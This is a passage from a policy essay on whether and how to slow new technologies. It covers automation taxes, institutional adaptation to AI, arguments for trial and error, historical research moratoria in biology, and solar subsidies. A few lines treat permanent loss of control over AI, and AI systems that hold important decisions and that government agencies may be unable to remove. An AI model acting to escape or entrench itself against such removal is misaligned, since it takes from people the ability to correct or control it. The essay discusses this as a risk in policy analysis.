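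The best tax is higher when more workers are still in the disrupted jobs, when the technology lowers their wages more, and when an extra dollar is worth more to them than to others. With γ at 2, a 12% fall in consumption makes an extra dollar worth 29% more. The tax should therefore fall to zero as these workers change jobs or retire.

| Disruption and model | Tax at first | How it ends | Welfare of displaced workers | Welfare of other workers |
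|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation (Beraja and Zorzi) | 5%, rising to about 7% over ten years | About zero by year 25 | Up 0.8% | Down 0.19% |
| Automation (Lehr and Restrepo) | 7 to 16% | 2.5% after 24 years in the lowest case | Up 2 to 4 points | Down 1 to 2 points |
| Chinese imports (Lehr and Restrepo) | 6 to 15% | 2% after 14 years in the lowest case | Up 1 to 3 points | Down 0.01 to 0.05 points |

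Lehr and Restrepo's ranges depend on whether workers can borrow and share risks. (Their introduction gives narrower ranges for the initial tax, 7.5 to 10% for automation and 5 to 10% for imports.) If workers can save, the best policy is to hold back automation completely for about five years, which gives them time to save and look for other work before their wages fall. This has the same effect as announcing the technology years in advance.

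Beraja and Zorzi's policy raises welfare by 0.2% overall, or about $100 a year for someone who spends $50,000. In an earlier version, Beraja and Zorzi (2022) estimated a 4% gain, so the case for some tax is firmer than any estimate of its benefit.

### Taxing the machines or slowing the research

Taxing the use of a technology can waste less money than slowing research on it. Suppose a new machine would save one firm $1,000 and another firm $20. A $50 tax deters only the second firm, so society loses $20, and the first firm pays $50 that the government can give to displaced workers. If slower research makes the machine $50 more expensive to build, the second firm still goes without it, but the first firm's extra $50 is used up in production, so society loses $70 and the government collects nothing.

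Lehr and Restrepo calculate that if automation technology had advanced 50% more slowly after 1985, welfare would have been 0.42% lower, even with no tax on automation. A similar slowdown in Chinese exporters' progress would have lowered welfare by 0.05%. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, faster progress always raises welfare if the best taxes are in place, because the government can use them to delay adoption. The evidence on workers therefore supports slowing deployment for a time, but not slowing research.

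Paying displaced workers directly would be better than either, if the government could identify them. Lehr and Restrepo note that the federal programme replaces less than one cent of each dollar that workers lose to trade. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that matching the benefits of their tax would cost about $19,000 for each displaced worker, or $1.1 trillion in total, compared with the programme's 2022 budget of $551 million.

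A gradual policy also needs political support until it is complete. Colombia planned a gradual opening to trade in 1990 but made most of its tariff cuts within two years, partly because officials feared that a change of political climate would stop a slower reform. Lehr and Restrepo calculate that tariffs should still have been at a quarter of their original level after ten years. The rapid cuts would have been right only if workers changed jobs at a rate of about 20% a year, and Lehr and Restrepo estimate the actual rate at 3%. Their calculation leaves out the risk that a slower reform would be stopped.

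### Early signs from AI

Call center work is one of the occupations most exposed to AI, and so far the effect there has been gradual. Global call center employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs (October 2026). That is a fall of a little under 2% a year, roughly the rate at which Lehr and Restrepo assume new entrants replace retiring workers. An industry can shrink at that pace by hiring fewer people, much as American factories did.

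The decline coincided with the spread of chatbots, but that doesn't prove that chatbots caused it. It has also hurt some workers. In the middle-income countries in the study, half of the workers who leave their jobs find other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

*Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical paper on how firms combine people and AI, describes conditions in which unemployment rises slowly and then jumps. Under those conditions, a government that waits for high unemployment before acting could be too late to use policies that work by giving advance notice. Beraja and Zorzi also find larger gains from slowing automation when wages in the affected jobs fall behind faster than they did after 1980.

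Automation may also reduce demand. Suppose ten firms sell to the same workers, and one firm replaces a $120 wage with a machine that costs $20. If the worker had spent the whole wage equally among the ten firms and finds no other job, the firm saves $100 and loses $12 of sales, while its competitors lose $108. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) proposes a tax equal to the loss that each firm imposes on its rivals. The case for the tax weakens as more displaced workers find new jobs.

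All these models assume that some jobs remain for displaced workers to move to. If AI came to do most kinds of work at once, there would be far fewer such jobs, and estimates based on clerks and textile workers would be a poor guide.

### How institutions adapt

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that restrictions on AI get harder to maintain as AI gets cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price.

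They describe how harm develops in five stages. Somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and that harm has wider effects. Restrictions act on development and spread. Adaptation accepts that the capability exists and has spread, and reduces the damage in one of three ways:

- Avoidance makes dangerous use harder or more costly. To protect an election from AI-made fakes, a government can criminalise interference, and social networks can check that account holders are human.
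- Defence prevents dangerous use from causing the initial harm. News organisations can mark genuine footage so that fewer voters believe the fakes.
- Remedy limits the wider effects. Officials can investigate openly and, in an extreme case, rerun the election.

To adapt, a society has to repeatedly identify risks, choose responses, carry them out and check whether they worked. Bernardi and colleagues call this capacity resilience. They acknowledge that AI may create problems faster than institutions can complete the cycle, and recommend that companies release powerful systems in stages to give people more time. Adaptation therefore reduces the need to slow a technology's spread but does not remove it.

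Small institutions can adjust quickly. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of its previous two editions. In November 2026, its public list for 2027 showed 1,665. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the STOC 2027 program committee wrote that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee now limits authors to five submissions, publishes every submission with its authors' names, and requires a video in which an author explains the work. A year earlier, STOC had offered authors optional AI feedback on their papers.

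Other conferences face the same pressure. ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, is limiting submissions from authors who supply no reviewer. The year before, it rejected a quarter of such papers without a full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee. But many of them were excellent, so limiting the whole group will probably keep out some good work.

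AI can also help institutions handle the extra work it creates. In *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, Feige (2026) notes that AI can make reviewing faster and better. If submissions double and each review takes half as long, the total reviewing time stays the same. But reviewers then rely on AI to judge work that AI helped to write, which is presumably one reason to want a human author to explain the paper on video.

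STOC could respond within a year because one committee writes its rules and a bad rule lasts only one edition. A legislature has to satisfy many more people, and its mistakes are harder to undo. STOC also changed its rules without knowing whether the new rules would work, and it will take at least one edition to find out.

Hurried adaptation can cause damage of its own. In mid-November 2026, a run of outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault grounded flights across the country. The Associated Press (November 2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...*, reported that organisations were racing to patch software flaws that AI had found, and that such patching can itself cause failures. The director of national intelligence blamed this patching for the National Security Agency's outage. Microsoft said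 its outage did not stem from AI, and officials and companies found no evidence that the outages were connected. Only the agency's outage is therefore reasonably good evidence that hurried patching causes failures.

An unpatched flaw is a state risk, and installing a patch is a step risk. Suppose a patch has a 1% chance of causing an outage if engineers install it immediately, and a 0.1% chance if they test it for two weeks first. If an attack would do as much damage as an outage, testing is worthwhile as long as the chance of an attack is below about 0.06% a day. AI that helps attackers find flaws quickly can push the daily risk above that level. Installing immediately is then the right choice, but a company that does so with 100 patches a year should expect about one outage a year.

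### The case for trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that people become safer mainly by trying things and correcting their mistakes. He criticised "trial without error", a rule that allows nothing new until somebody has shown it to be harmless. Nobody can show that in advance, he argued, because people discover many dangers only through experience. The rule also fails to account for the older dangers that a new technology would reduce.

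Wildavsky gave jogging as one example. A runner's chance of a heart attack goes up during a run, but regular running lowers the chance overall. Someone who tried to avoid every moment of extra danger would give up the larger benefit. Wildavsky thought that most technologies mix safety and danger in this way, and that people cannot keep the safety while banning the danger. He also argued that economic growth makes societies safer, since richer ones can afford better medicine and stronger buildings and recover faster from disasters.

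Wildavsky therefore preferred resilience to anticipation. He thought a society should keep general resources that are useful in any emergency, such as wealth, knowledge and spare capacity, rather than spend heavily to prevent particular dangers that may never appear. He reserved anticipation mainly for dangers that people can predict and know how to prevent.

He accepted that parts of a system may suffer so that the whole becomes stronger, and the China shock is a fairly good example. The exposed towns recovered by creating different jobs, largely for different people. That is a success if adjustment is measured by the number of jobs, but not if it is measured by how the original workers fared. This kind of resilience is easier to defend if the winners compensate the losers, which hardly happened in the United States.

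Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, applied similar reasoning to the digital economy in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argued that people should generally be free to try new technologies and business models unless someone can make a compelling case that they will cause serious harm. He warned that if governments base policy on worst cases, "best-case scenarios will never come about". His main example was the commercial internet, which US policy in the 1990s allowed to develop largely without prior approval.

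Thierer wanted courts, consumer protection agencies, education and social norms to deal with harms as they appeared. He pointed out that people have often feared a technology, learned to live with it and eventually come to value it. In 1890, for instance, portable cameras provoked alarm about privacy, and people later developed manners and laws for using them. Such examples show that people can adapt without a slowdown, but they are weaker evidence that people can adapt to a technology that changes again before new manners have formed.

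In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that society already has time to adjust. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products that use them, and the adoption of those products. Adoption is slow because organisations have to change their procedures, train people and satisfy regulators. Electric motors, for example, brought large gains in factories only after about forty years, when owners redesigned buildings and reorganised work to suit them.

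Narayanan and Kapoor also show that a technology can get a lot of publicity but little use. In one 2024 survey, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In risky settings, failures slow adoption further. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, missed two thirds of cases when researchers tested it in a hospital. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI's largest effects will take decades, and they favor resilience over restrictions on who may build AI.

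The decline in call centre employment is consistent with this view, but the doubling of STOC submissions is not. Adoption is slow where many people have to cooperate, but it can be very fast where one person can act alone. A company that replaces its telephone staff has to rebuild part of its business. A researcher can draft a paper with AI without anyone's permission, and the conference organisers receive it whether or not they have adapted.

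Slow average adoption also gives little protection against harms that a few users can cause. The risk of a cyberattack depends on how soon the quickest attackers and the slowest defenders adopt new tools. A hospital that takes years to approve new software may avoid a bad diagnostic tool, but the same delay may leave it open to attack.

### A century's advances in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse (2025) ask what would happen if AI took over most research and sped it up enormously. They imagine all the scientific and technological advances of 1925 to 2025 arriving within ten years, while people think and make decisions at their usual speed. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons would then come 28 months after the bombing of Hiroshima instead of 23 years, and the Cuban missile crisis would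 last 31 hours instead of 13 days.

MacAskill and Moorhouse consider such a speed plausible because AI's capacity for research is growing far faster than the number of human researchers. They expect it to bring several problems close together, including new weapons, seizures of power and questions about the rights of digital minds. Advanced AI might help solve some of these problems, but they argue that people need to prepare for others because the important decisions may come before that help is available.

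Change compressed in this way would outpace the kind of adjustment economists have measured. At Lehr and Restrepo's rate of 2.7% a year, about 35% of workers in routine jobs move to other work if automation takes 16 years to get halfway. Only about 4% do if automation gets halfway in 1.6 years.

Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that discoveries don't transform an economy until people adopt them, and that many discoveries first require slow experiments and construction. This is a good reason to doubt that a century of *economic* change could fit into ten years. The argument is less reassuring about weapons, since one government can adopt a new weapon without waiting for the rest of the economy. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a society could have decades to adjust to automated offices but only months to respond to a new kind of weapon.

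### Which mistakes people can correct

Trial and error, like Collingridge's preference for decisions that are easy to correct, depends on people surviving their mistakes. Many mistakes cause harm that people survive but can only partly repair.

| Harm | What people can put right | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A flood of weak conference papers | The rules for the next edition | Reviewers' wasted time |
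| An outage after a hurried patch | The service, often within days | Losses during the outage |
| Lost occupations | Income, through payments or new work | Lost years of a career |
| A deadly engineered pandemic | Defences against the next one | The deaths |
| Extinction or permanent loss of control over AI | Nothing | The whole loss |

Wildavsky and Thierer both allow for the case in the last row. Wildavsky accepted anticipation for predictable dangers, and Thierer accepted some precaution against harms that are immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. They disagree with advocates of a slowdown mainly about how much evidence should be needed to put a technology in that category. It makes no sense to wait for direct proof when the proof would be the catastrophe itself, but regulators could ban almost anything if a disaster only had to be conceivable.

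The adaptation framework has the same limit. One remedy Bernardi and colleagues suggest for AI systems that have taken over important decisions is for government agencies to remove them from power. This assumes that the agencies still can. If agencies might lose that ability, only measures put in place beforehand will help.

Some correctable harms also become harder to correct over time. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a labour market disruption that leads to economic hardship, public anger and political instability. A government can pay displaced workers fairly easily in the first year, but it may not be able to once the unrest has weakened the institutions that would make the payments.

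## What happened when research was halted or restricted

In July 1974 eleven American biologists asked their colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, though no one had been hurt. Researchers had just learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA from another. Paul Berg of Stanford, who led the group, had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He had postponed the work because the virus caused tumours in rodents and other scientists worried that the bacteria might escape.

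The group's letter covered two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other joined DNA from tumour-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Researchers could carry on with most other gene splicing.

The halt lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with a rule that precautions should match the estimated danger. Low-risk work could go ahead in an ordinary laboratory. Riskier work needed filtered air, sealed cabinets and bacteria too weak to survive outside, and a few experiments stayed off limits. Nobody yet had bacteria that weak, so the microbiologist Roy Curtiss spent more than a year breeding some.

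The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued rules on this model in 1976. ORF Middle East, a research institute, says the Asilomar guidelines also influenced the biosafety levels that laboratories now use worldwide. NIH began to relax its rules within three years, as the feared accidents did not happen. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the rules with a policy for all biological hazards that would also reduce administrative requirements for low-risk research.

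No one has reported a breach of the 1974 halt. The rules that followed worked less well once researchers were close to a product. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing to copy the rat insulin gene used a carrier molecule that NIH had not yet certified, then destroyed the result and started again. Genentech avoided the strictest rules by building the human gene from chemicals instead of extracting it from cells, and in 1978 it became the first to produce human insulin this way. Its rivals at Harvard had to take their human DNA to a high-security laboratory in England, where they contaminated their samples.

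These harms were real but small. American regulators approved Genentech's insulin in 1982, eight years after the letter, and the halt accounted for at most seven months of that time. James Watson, who signed the letter, later thought the alarm had been a mistake. The danger was indeed much smaller than people feared, but nobody knew that in 1974, and a seven-month delay was a small sacrifice for time to design precautions.

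### A treaty and a secret weapons programme

The organisers of Asilomar left biological weapons off the agenda. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force a month after the meeting. It bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The United States had already ended its own programme in 1969. It lost little by doing so, because it had nuclear weapons and saw little use for biological ones. It turned part of the programme's main laboratory into a cancer research centre.

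The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and then expanded its programme. It set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug organisation, to apply the new genetics to weapons. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, later said it employed more than 30,000 people at its height. By his account, its scientists made germs such as plague and anthrax resistant to antibiotics, which is close to the first kind of experiment Berg's group had asked everyone to stop.

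In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped into the air from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments were suspicious but could not prove anything until a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the biological weapons programme in 1992. The biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues then mapped where the victims had been, and found that nearly all had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the same day.

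The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's main sponsors, violated it for about twenty years in a program with tens of thousands of employees, and there were no inspectors to catch it. Soviet officials seem to have assumed that the Americans were cheating too. In models of rivalry, this kind of distrust makes racing rational. Talks on a system of inspections collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would miss cheaters and expose the secrets of honest companies.

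This is the strongest historical evidence against relying on promises. It applies most directly to weapons that a government wants and can make in secret, and less to university scientists, who build their careers by publishing their work.

### Experiments that make viruses more dangerous

In 2011 the virologists Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka each announced that they had made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could pass between mammals. Estimates of H5N1's fatality rate among infected people range from 1 to 60%, compared with 2 to 5% for the 1918 influenza, according to *Dangerous Science* (Rozell, 2020). In January 2012 the leading influenza laboratories agreed to pause such work for 60 days, and they ended up pausing it for a year. Meanwhile, an American advisory board recommended withholding the methods from publication, then reversed itself, and both papers appeared in full.

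In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza or the coronaviruses behind SARS and MERS more dangerous. Such work is often called gain-of-function research. The pause stopped 21 projects. NIH later exempted ten of them, including work to produce mice for testing MERS treatments, and lifted the pause in December 2017.

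Officials used the pause to commission a risk-benefit analysis that ran to more than a thousand pages, but it didn't settle the dispute. Rozell argues that no way of valuing research is both quantitative and comprehensive, and that a risk assessment depends on value judgments its readers may not share. The pause ended with a new review panel, which by early 2019 had approved bird flu projects by both Fouchier and Kawaoka. Curtiss had been able to breed a weaker bacterium because scientists at Asilomar had specified what was needed, but nobody had specified what finding would end the dispute over viruses.

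People disagreed about what the pause covered, so it is also hard to say who broke it. In 2016 NIH let the research group EcoHealth Alliance continue altering bat coronaviruses with partners in Wuhan, on condition that it report any virus that grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021 NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to report such a result promptly, but EcoHealth disputed this.

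A presidential order in May 2025 suspended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and set deadlines for permanent rules within months. Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines had passed by September without any new rules, and that there were signs NIH was still paying for risky work. The rules came out in July 2026, fourteen months after the order.

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for work that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a germ spread more easily, helping it evade vaccines and recreating an extinct one. Borderline projects may go ahead if an independent board finds that they fall outside the ban. Researchers must declare in writing whether their work is banned or borderline, and those who fail to report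 such work can lose federal funding for up to five years. The board may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is harmless. At that maximum rate, a laboratory that wrongly clears four projects has a 68% chance (1 − 0.75^4) of having at least one audited.

The 2025 suspension stays in place until each agency has issued guidance and the board exists. The policy allows agencies 180 days, until mid-January 2027, but NIH's notice to grant holders, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), gives 120 days, until mid-November 2026. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page lists the flagged projects as paused until the agency's own requirements are ready, so the pause has no firm end date.

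SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter rules fear the vague wording will cause confusion. One of the seven outcomes, for instance, is a change in the range of animals a germ can infect. Vaccine researchers cause such a change whenever they adapt a human virus to mice, and the ban may or may not cover them, depending on how officials interpret "significant negative societal consequences". CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology objects to the policy because it believes the policy will weaken the response to future outbreaks. The society's strategy chief would rather spend money on safer laboratories and training.

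The policy does not stop privately funded research. The government says that stopping it would require new legislation. Institutions that accept federal money only have to report such work each year. The ban's effect therefore depends on what scientists do when one government stops funding their work.

### How stem-cell scientists responded to a funding limit

Economists have measured the response to restrictions on research with human embryonic stem cells, which can turn into any type of cell in the body. Scientists first isolated these cells in 1998, by a method that destroys embryos. In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal funding only for research on cell lines that already existed. States, companies and donors could still fund research on any line. Most of the approved lines turned out to have little value for treating patients, because mouse cells had contaminated them.

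In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) estimated how this limit affected American research. They took 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells that an NIH report had identified just before the decision, and counted how many later papers from the United States and how many from elsewhere cited them each year. Almost any new work in the field would have had to cite at least one of the 16.

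A fall in the American share could have had other causes, such as the growth of science in Asia, so Furman and colleagues compared the restricted field with one that the limit did not affect. They chose RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. It also began with an American breakthrough in 1998 and seemed about as exciting, and laboratories could not easily move from one field to the other.

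Suppose, for example, that foreign papers double in both fields, while American papers double in RNA interference but grow by only 20% in stem cells. If American stem-cell research had kept up, it would also have doubled. It reached only 1.2 times its old level, which is 40% below the expected 2 times.

| Period | American stem-cell output relative to expectation |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% lower |
| 2002–2003 | 59% lower |
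| 2004–2007 | 29% lower |
| 2007 alone | No statistically clear difference |

Scientists at the top 25 American universities had nearly caught up soon after 2003, while those elsewhere never fully did. Rich universities could raise private money. Harvard, for example, founded a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had about $50 million from donors by 2006. It kept the work physically separate from anything the federal government paid for. State money came too late to start the recovery, because New Jersey awarded the first state research grants only in December 2005.

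The other group were scientists who worked with foreign partners. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign co-authors fell in 2001 but not afterwards, while papers by Americans alone fell much further.

The limit cannot explain all of the early fall. Papers take six months to a year to appear, so a decision made in August 2001 could have had little effect on that year's output. Furman and colleagues suggest that uncertainty after the 2000 election had already discouraged researchers. The result also depends on what the research is compared with. American output was clearly lower only in 2002 and 2003 when compared with other kinds of stem-cell research, though they distrust that comparison because laboratories could switch from one kind of research to the other.

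Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, found no significant effect on the total. They counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010, and scientists in the United States contributed to 34% of them, the same share as in RNA interference. The two studies are compatible because only 42 of those papers appeared in the first five years, so even a deep early slump barely changes the total up to 2010.

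Vakili and colleagues also show that the work became concentrated in US states that funded it, with California alone producing 30% of American papers. Abroad, it grew in countries with permissive rules.

| Countries | Share of embryonic stem-cell papers | Share of RNA interference papers |
|---|---|---|
| United States (federal funding limit) | 34% | 34% |
| Permissive, such as Britain, China and Israel | 54% | 37% |
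| Restrictive, such as Germany, Japan and Italy | 11% | 25% |

Countries that restricted the research itself ended up with less than half their expected share, while the United States, which limited one source of funding, kept the same share. Public attitudes may explain part of the difference, since fewer scientists probably wanted to do the work in the countries that passed strict laws.

The American limit succeeded in keeping most public money out of research that many taxpayers thought wrong, but it did not prevent the knowledge from being developed. Some scientists in China, India and Brazil saw American reluctance as their opportunity. A similar limit on virus research could do harm if it moved experiments to less careful laboratories. But less of that work is likely to move, because donors are much easier to find for research into a diabetes cure than for research that makes influenza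 more contagious.

### Gene-edited children

The next case depended almost entirely on scientists' own restraint. Edits to an embryo's genes are heritable if the embryo becomes a child, because the child can pass them on. In December 2015, scientists at an international meeting in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to create children from edited embryos until the method was safe and society broadly agreed. Researchers could still edit embryos they would never implant.

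This restraint lasted less than three years. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born later. Chinese investigators found that he had forged ethical approval. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans and had not made them public.

A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui, who had created the first gene-edited babies, to three years in prison, and China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. In a survey published in 2020, 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited heritable genome editing and none expressly permitted it. No one has publicly confirmed another such birth since his conviction, although a clinic would have reason to keep one secret.

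Few people lose anything by waiting for heritable genome editing, because most couples who carry a serious genetic disease can have a healthy child by testing several embryos and implanting an unaffected one. But holding back may become harder. In 2025 the start-up Preventive announced about $30 million for research into whether heritable editing can be made safe, and a company with investors will have a stronger reason than a lone scientist to press for permission. In the same year, three organisations in the gene-therapy field called for a ten-year moratorium.

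The rule failed to prevent He Jiankui's experiment, but it partly succeeded, since the harm was limited to three children and governments then tightened their laws. If an experiment involved an organism that could spread by itself, tightening the laws afterwards might be too late.

### Mirror-image bacteria

Biologists now face that problem with mirror bacteria, which nobody has built. Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but all known life uses the same form of each, such as right-handed DNA. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. Human antibodies and antibiotics might not work against it, and the viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might not recognise it, so it could spread through people, crops and wildlife.

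In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror organisms. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* describes their appeal as a call for a moratorium and a public dialogue. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, some of them had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it. Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that the European Union, the United States and China had all funded such projects, some as recently as 2019.

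In July 2026, Ireland found no group known to be building a mirror organism. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) nonetheless states that scientists have begun early work towards mirror bacteria. Both can be true because researchers who want only mirror molecules are also making parts that a mirror cell would need, and have already built enzymes that copy mirror DNA. Glickstein's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) puts the first mirror organism perhaps ten to thirty years away.

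So far people have used the time mainly to meet and write rules. The National Academies in Washington held a workshop on the science and possible limits. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended starting with a code of conduct and voluntary promises by scientists and funders, and regulating key technologies later. ECOticias, an environmental news site, reports that a UNESCO ethics committee favours a global moratorium and that two American foundations have refused to fund the creation of mirror organisms. The American policy of July 2026 went further. It classifies creating mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, and so bars federal money for it.

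The remaining dispute is about how early to stop. Mirror proteins last longer in the body than ordinary ones and could make good drugs. The best way to make them in quantity might be a mirror ribosome, a reversed copy of the machinery that assembles proteins, which is also one of the hardest parts of a mirror cell to build. *Mirror Life* (2025), a post on the debate, cites a *Nature* commentary on whether such research should stop at all, written by Ting Zhu, whose laboratory makes mirror molecules. In GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), the adviser Gérard Escher argues for a few clear, narrow red lines instead of sweeping rules against every danger.

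Banning only the finished mirror organism would give up almost no benefits, but someone could still legally assemble every part and be one step away from making it. Banning the mirror ribosome would leave a wider margin, but might deprive patients of useful drugs. This choice is easier to make now than it will be once companies depend on mirror ribosomes. Nobody has broken the moratorium, but this is weak evidence that it works, because nobody is yet able to break it.

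### How common is restraint?

Katja Grace of AI Impacts drew partly on history when she argued for considering a slowdown of AI. She listed technologies that people seem to have held back even though they were feasible and valuable. Her list includes several of the cases above, as well as human cloning, nuclear power, genetically modified food, new recreational drugs and geoengineering. AI Impacts later studied some of these in more detail, along with vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

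One of her examples shows how much harm restraint can do. After some vaccinated children developed rheumatic fever in a small trial in the 1960s, American regulators effectively blocked vaccines against group A streptococcus from the 1970s until the mid-2000s. The bacterium kills around 500,000 people a year, so if a vaccine had prevented even a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would have meant 50,000 more deaths. But nobody knows whether one would have, and almost twenty years after the rule ended, no vaccine had been licensed.

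The same uncertainty affects much of the list, because when people don't pursue a technology, nobody finds out for certain whether it would have worked or been profitable. Human cloning may be rare because of laws and disgust, or because few people want a clone. Grace's examples refute the claim that people always build whatever is possible and profitable, but they cannot show how often people refrain, because she looked for cases of restraint and did not count the cases where it failed.

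Cases of successful restraint are hard to count because they leave few records. Suppose scientists consider 100 dangerous projects. They quietly drop 50 after talking to colleagues, and the other 50 become public disputes, ten of which end in a lasting halt. A historian who studies only the disputes will conclude that restraint works 20% of the time, when the true figure is 60%. Berg's postponed experiment would also have been forgotten if it had not led to his letter.

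Secrecy biases the count in the opposite direction. If someone breaks a halt and is never caught, the halt looks like a success. The Biological Weapons Convention might still look like one if nobody had defected from Biopreparat. Nobody knows which of these two biases is larger.

The known cases also differ too much for a simple success rate to mean anything.

| Case | Expected reward | Who could do the work | Could outsiders see a breach? | Result |
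|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing, 1974–75 | Scientific, with little profit yet | A small group of laboratories | Usually, through publications | No reported breach |
| Biological weapons | Military | Governments | Rarely | Soviet cheating for about 20 years |
| Virus experiments, 2014–17 | Scientific | Specialists who relied on grants | Usually, but they disputed the definition | Mostly held |
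| Embryonic stem cells, 2001–09 | Possible cures | Many laboratories with other funds | Yes, and other funding was legal | Work moved and recovered |
| Heritable gene editing | Small but growing | Many laboratories and clinics | Only if someone talks | One known offender |
| Mirror bacteria | None yet | Nobody yet | Unknown | Untested |

### Where restraint held

Halts held best when the people who could do the work shared the worry, or at least depended on people who did. Biologists in 1974 and influenza researchers in 2012 wrote their own moratoriums. Both groups were small, and their members needed grants and journals. Stem-cell scientists mostly rejected the reason for the limit on their research and had other sources of money, so they found ways around it.

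The rules also covered a few experiments that a scientist could recognise and left related work open. An ambitious researcher could follow Berg's letter and still splice genes, or follow the rule on heritable editing and still use the same tools to treat adults. Such alternatives make compliance easier and breaches easier to identify. The pauses on virus research had vaguer limits, and disputes over them have lasted more than a decade.

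The 1974 halt had another advantage over most of the others because the scientists who proposed it also called for a meeting to decide what should replace it. The meeting produced practical tasks that laboratories could finish. This kept the halt short, limited the disruption it caused, and gave scientists who disliked the delay a reason to help end it properly.

Perhaps the most important condition is that those who gave up the work lost little at the time. Gene splicing had no products in 1974, couples had alternatives to heritable editing, and the United States had nuclear weapons when it gave up biological ones. The first known violation of the gene-splicing rules came within three years, once laboratories were racing to make insulin. None of the halts that held required companies to give up a product already earning them large sums, or a government to give up a weapon it believed its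 rival was building.

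## What happened when safer technologies were pushed ahead

The profit motive, which undermines attempts to halt a technology, can help a push for a safer one because companies make money by joining in. Solar power is the largest example.

### Paying people to buy solar panels

In the 1990s solar panels worked, but their electricity cost many times as much as power from coal. Germany subsidised them anyway, first through programmes for 1,000 and then 100,000 rooftops, and from 2000 mainly through feed-in tariffs. These guarantee a price for solar electricity, fixed when the owner installs the panels and usually far above what other power stations receive. In 1997 the European Commission proposed 500,000 solar installations across the European Union by 2010. Lobel and Perakis, in *Consumer Choice Model For Forecasting Demand And Designing Incentives For Solar Technology*, note that Germany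 alone passed that number. Japan, China and many other countries offered similar payments.

Prices tend to fall as manufacturers gain experience, and a learning curve gives the percentage fall each time the total quantity ever sold doubles. ITRPV's *International Technology Roadmap for Photovoltaics* (2026) puts the fall for solar panels at about 26% per doubling between 1976 and 2025. Manufacturers had shipped 3.1 gigawatts of panels by the end of 2003 and 3,178 gigawatts by the end of 2025, which is about 1,025 times as much, or ten doublings. Ten falls of 26% leave about 5% of the 2003 price (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05), so the curve implies a total fall of about 95%.

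The actual fall was even steeper, from several dollars per watt to nine cents, but not all of it came from learning. At the end of 2025, factories could make about twice as many panels a year as they had shipped that year, and PV Tech reports that a price war in China had left many leading manufacturers unprofitable.

The first of those ten doublings took 3.1 gigawatts of sales, while the next will take 3,178 gigawatts, or four and a half years of shipments at the 2025 rate. Governments therefore move a technology along its curve most easily at the start, when few others are buying it.

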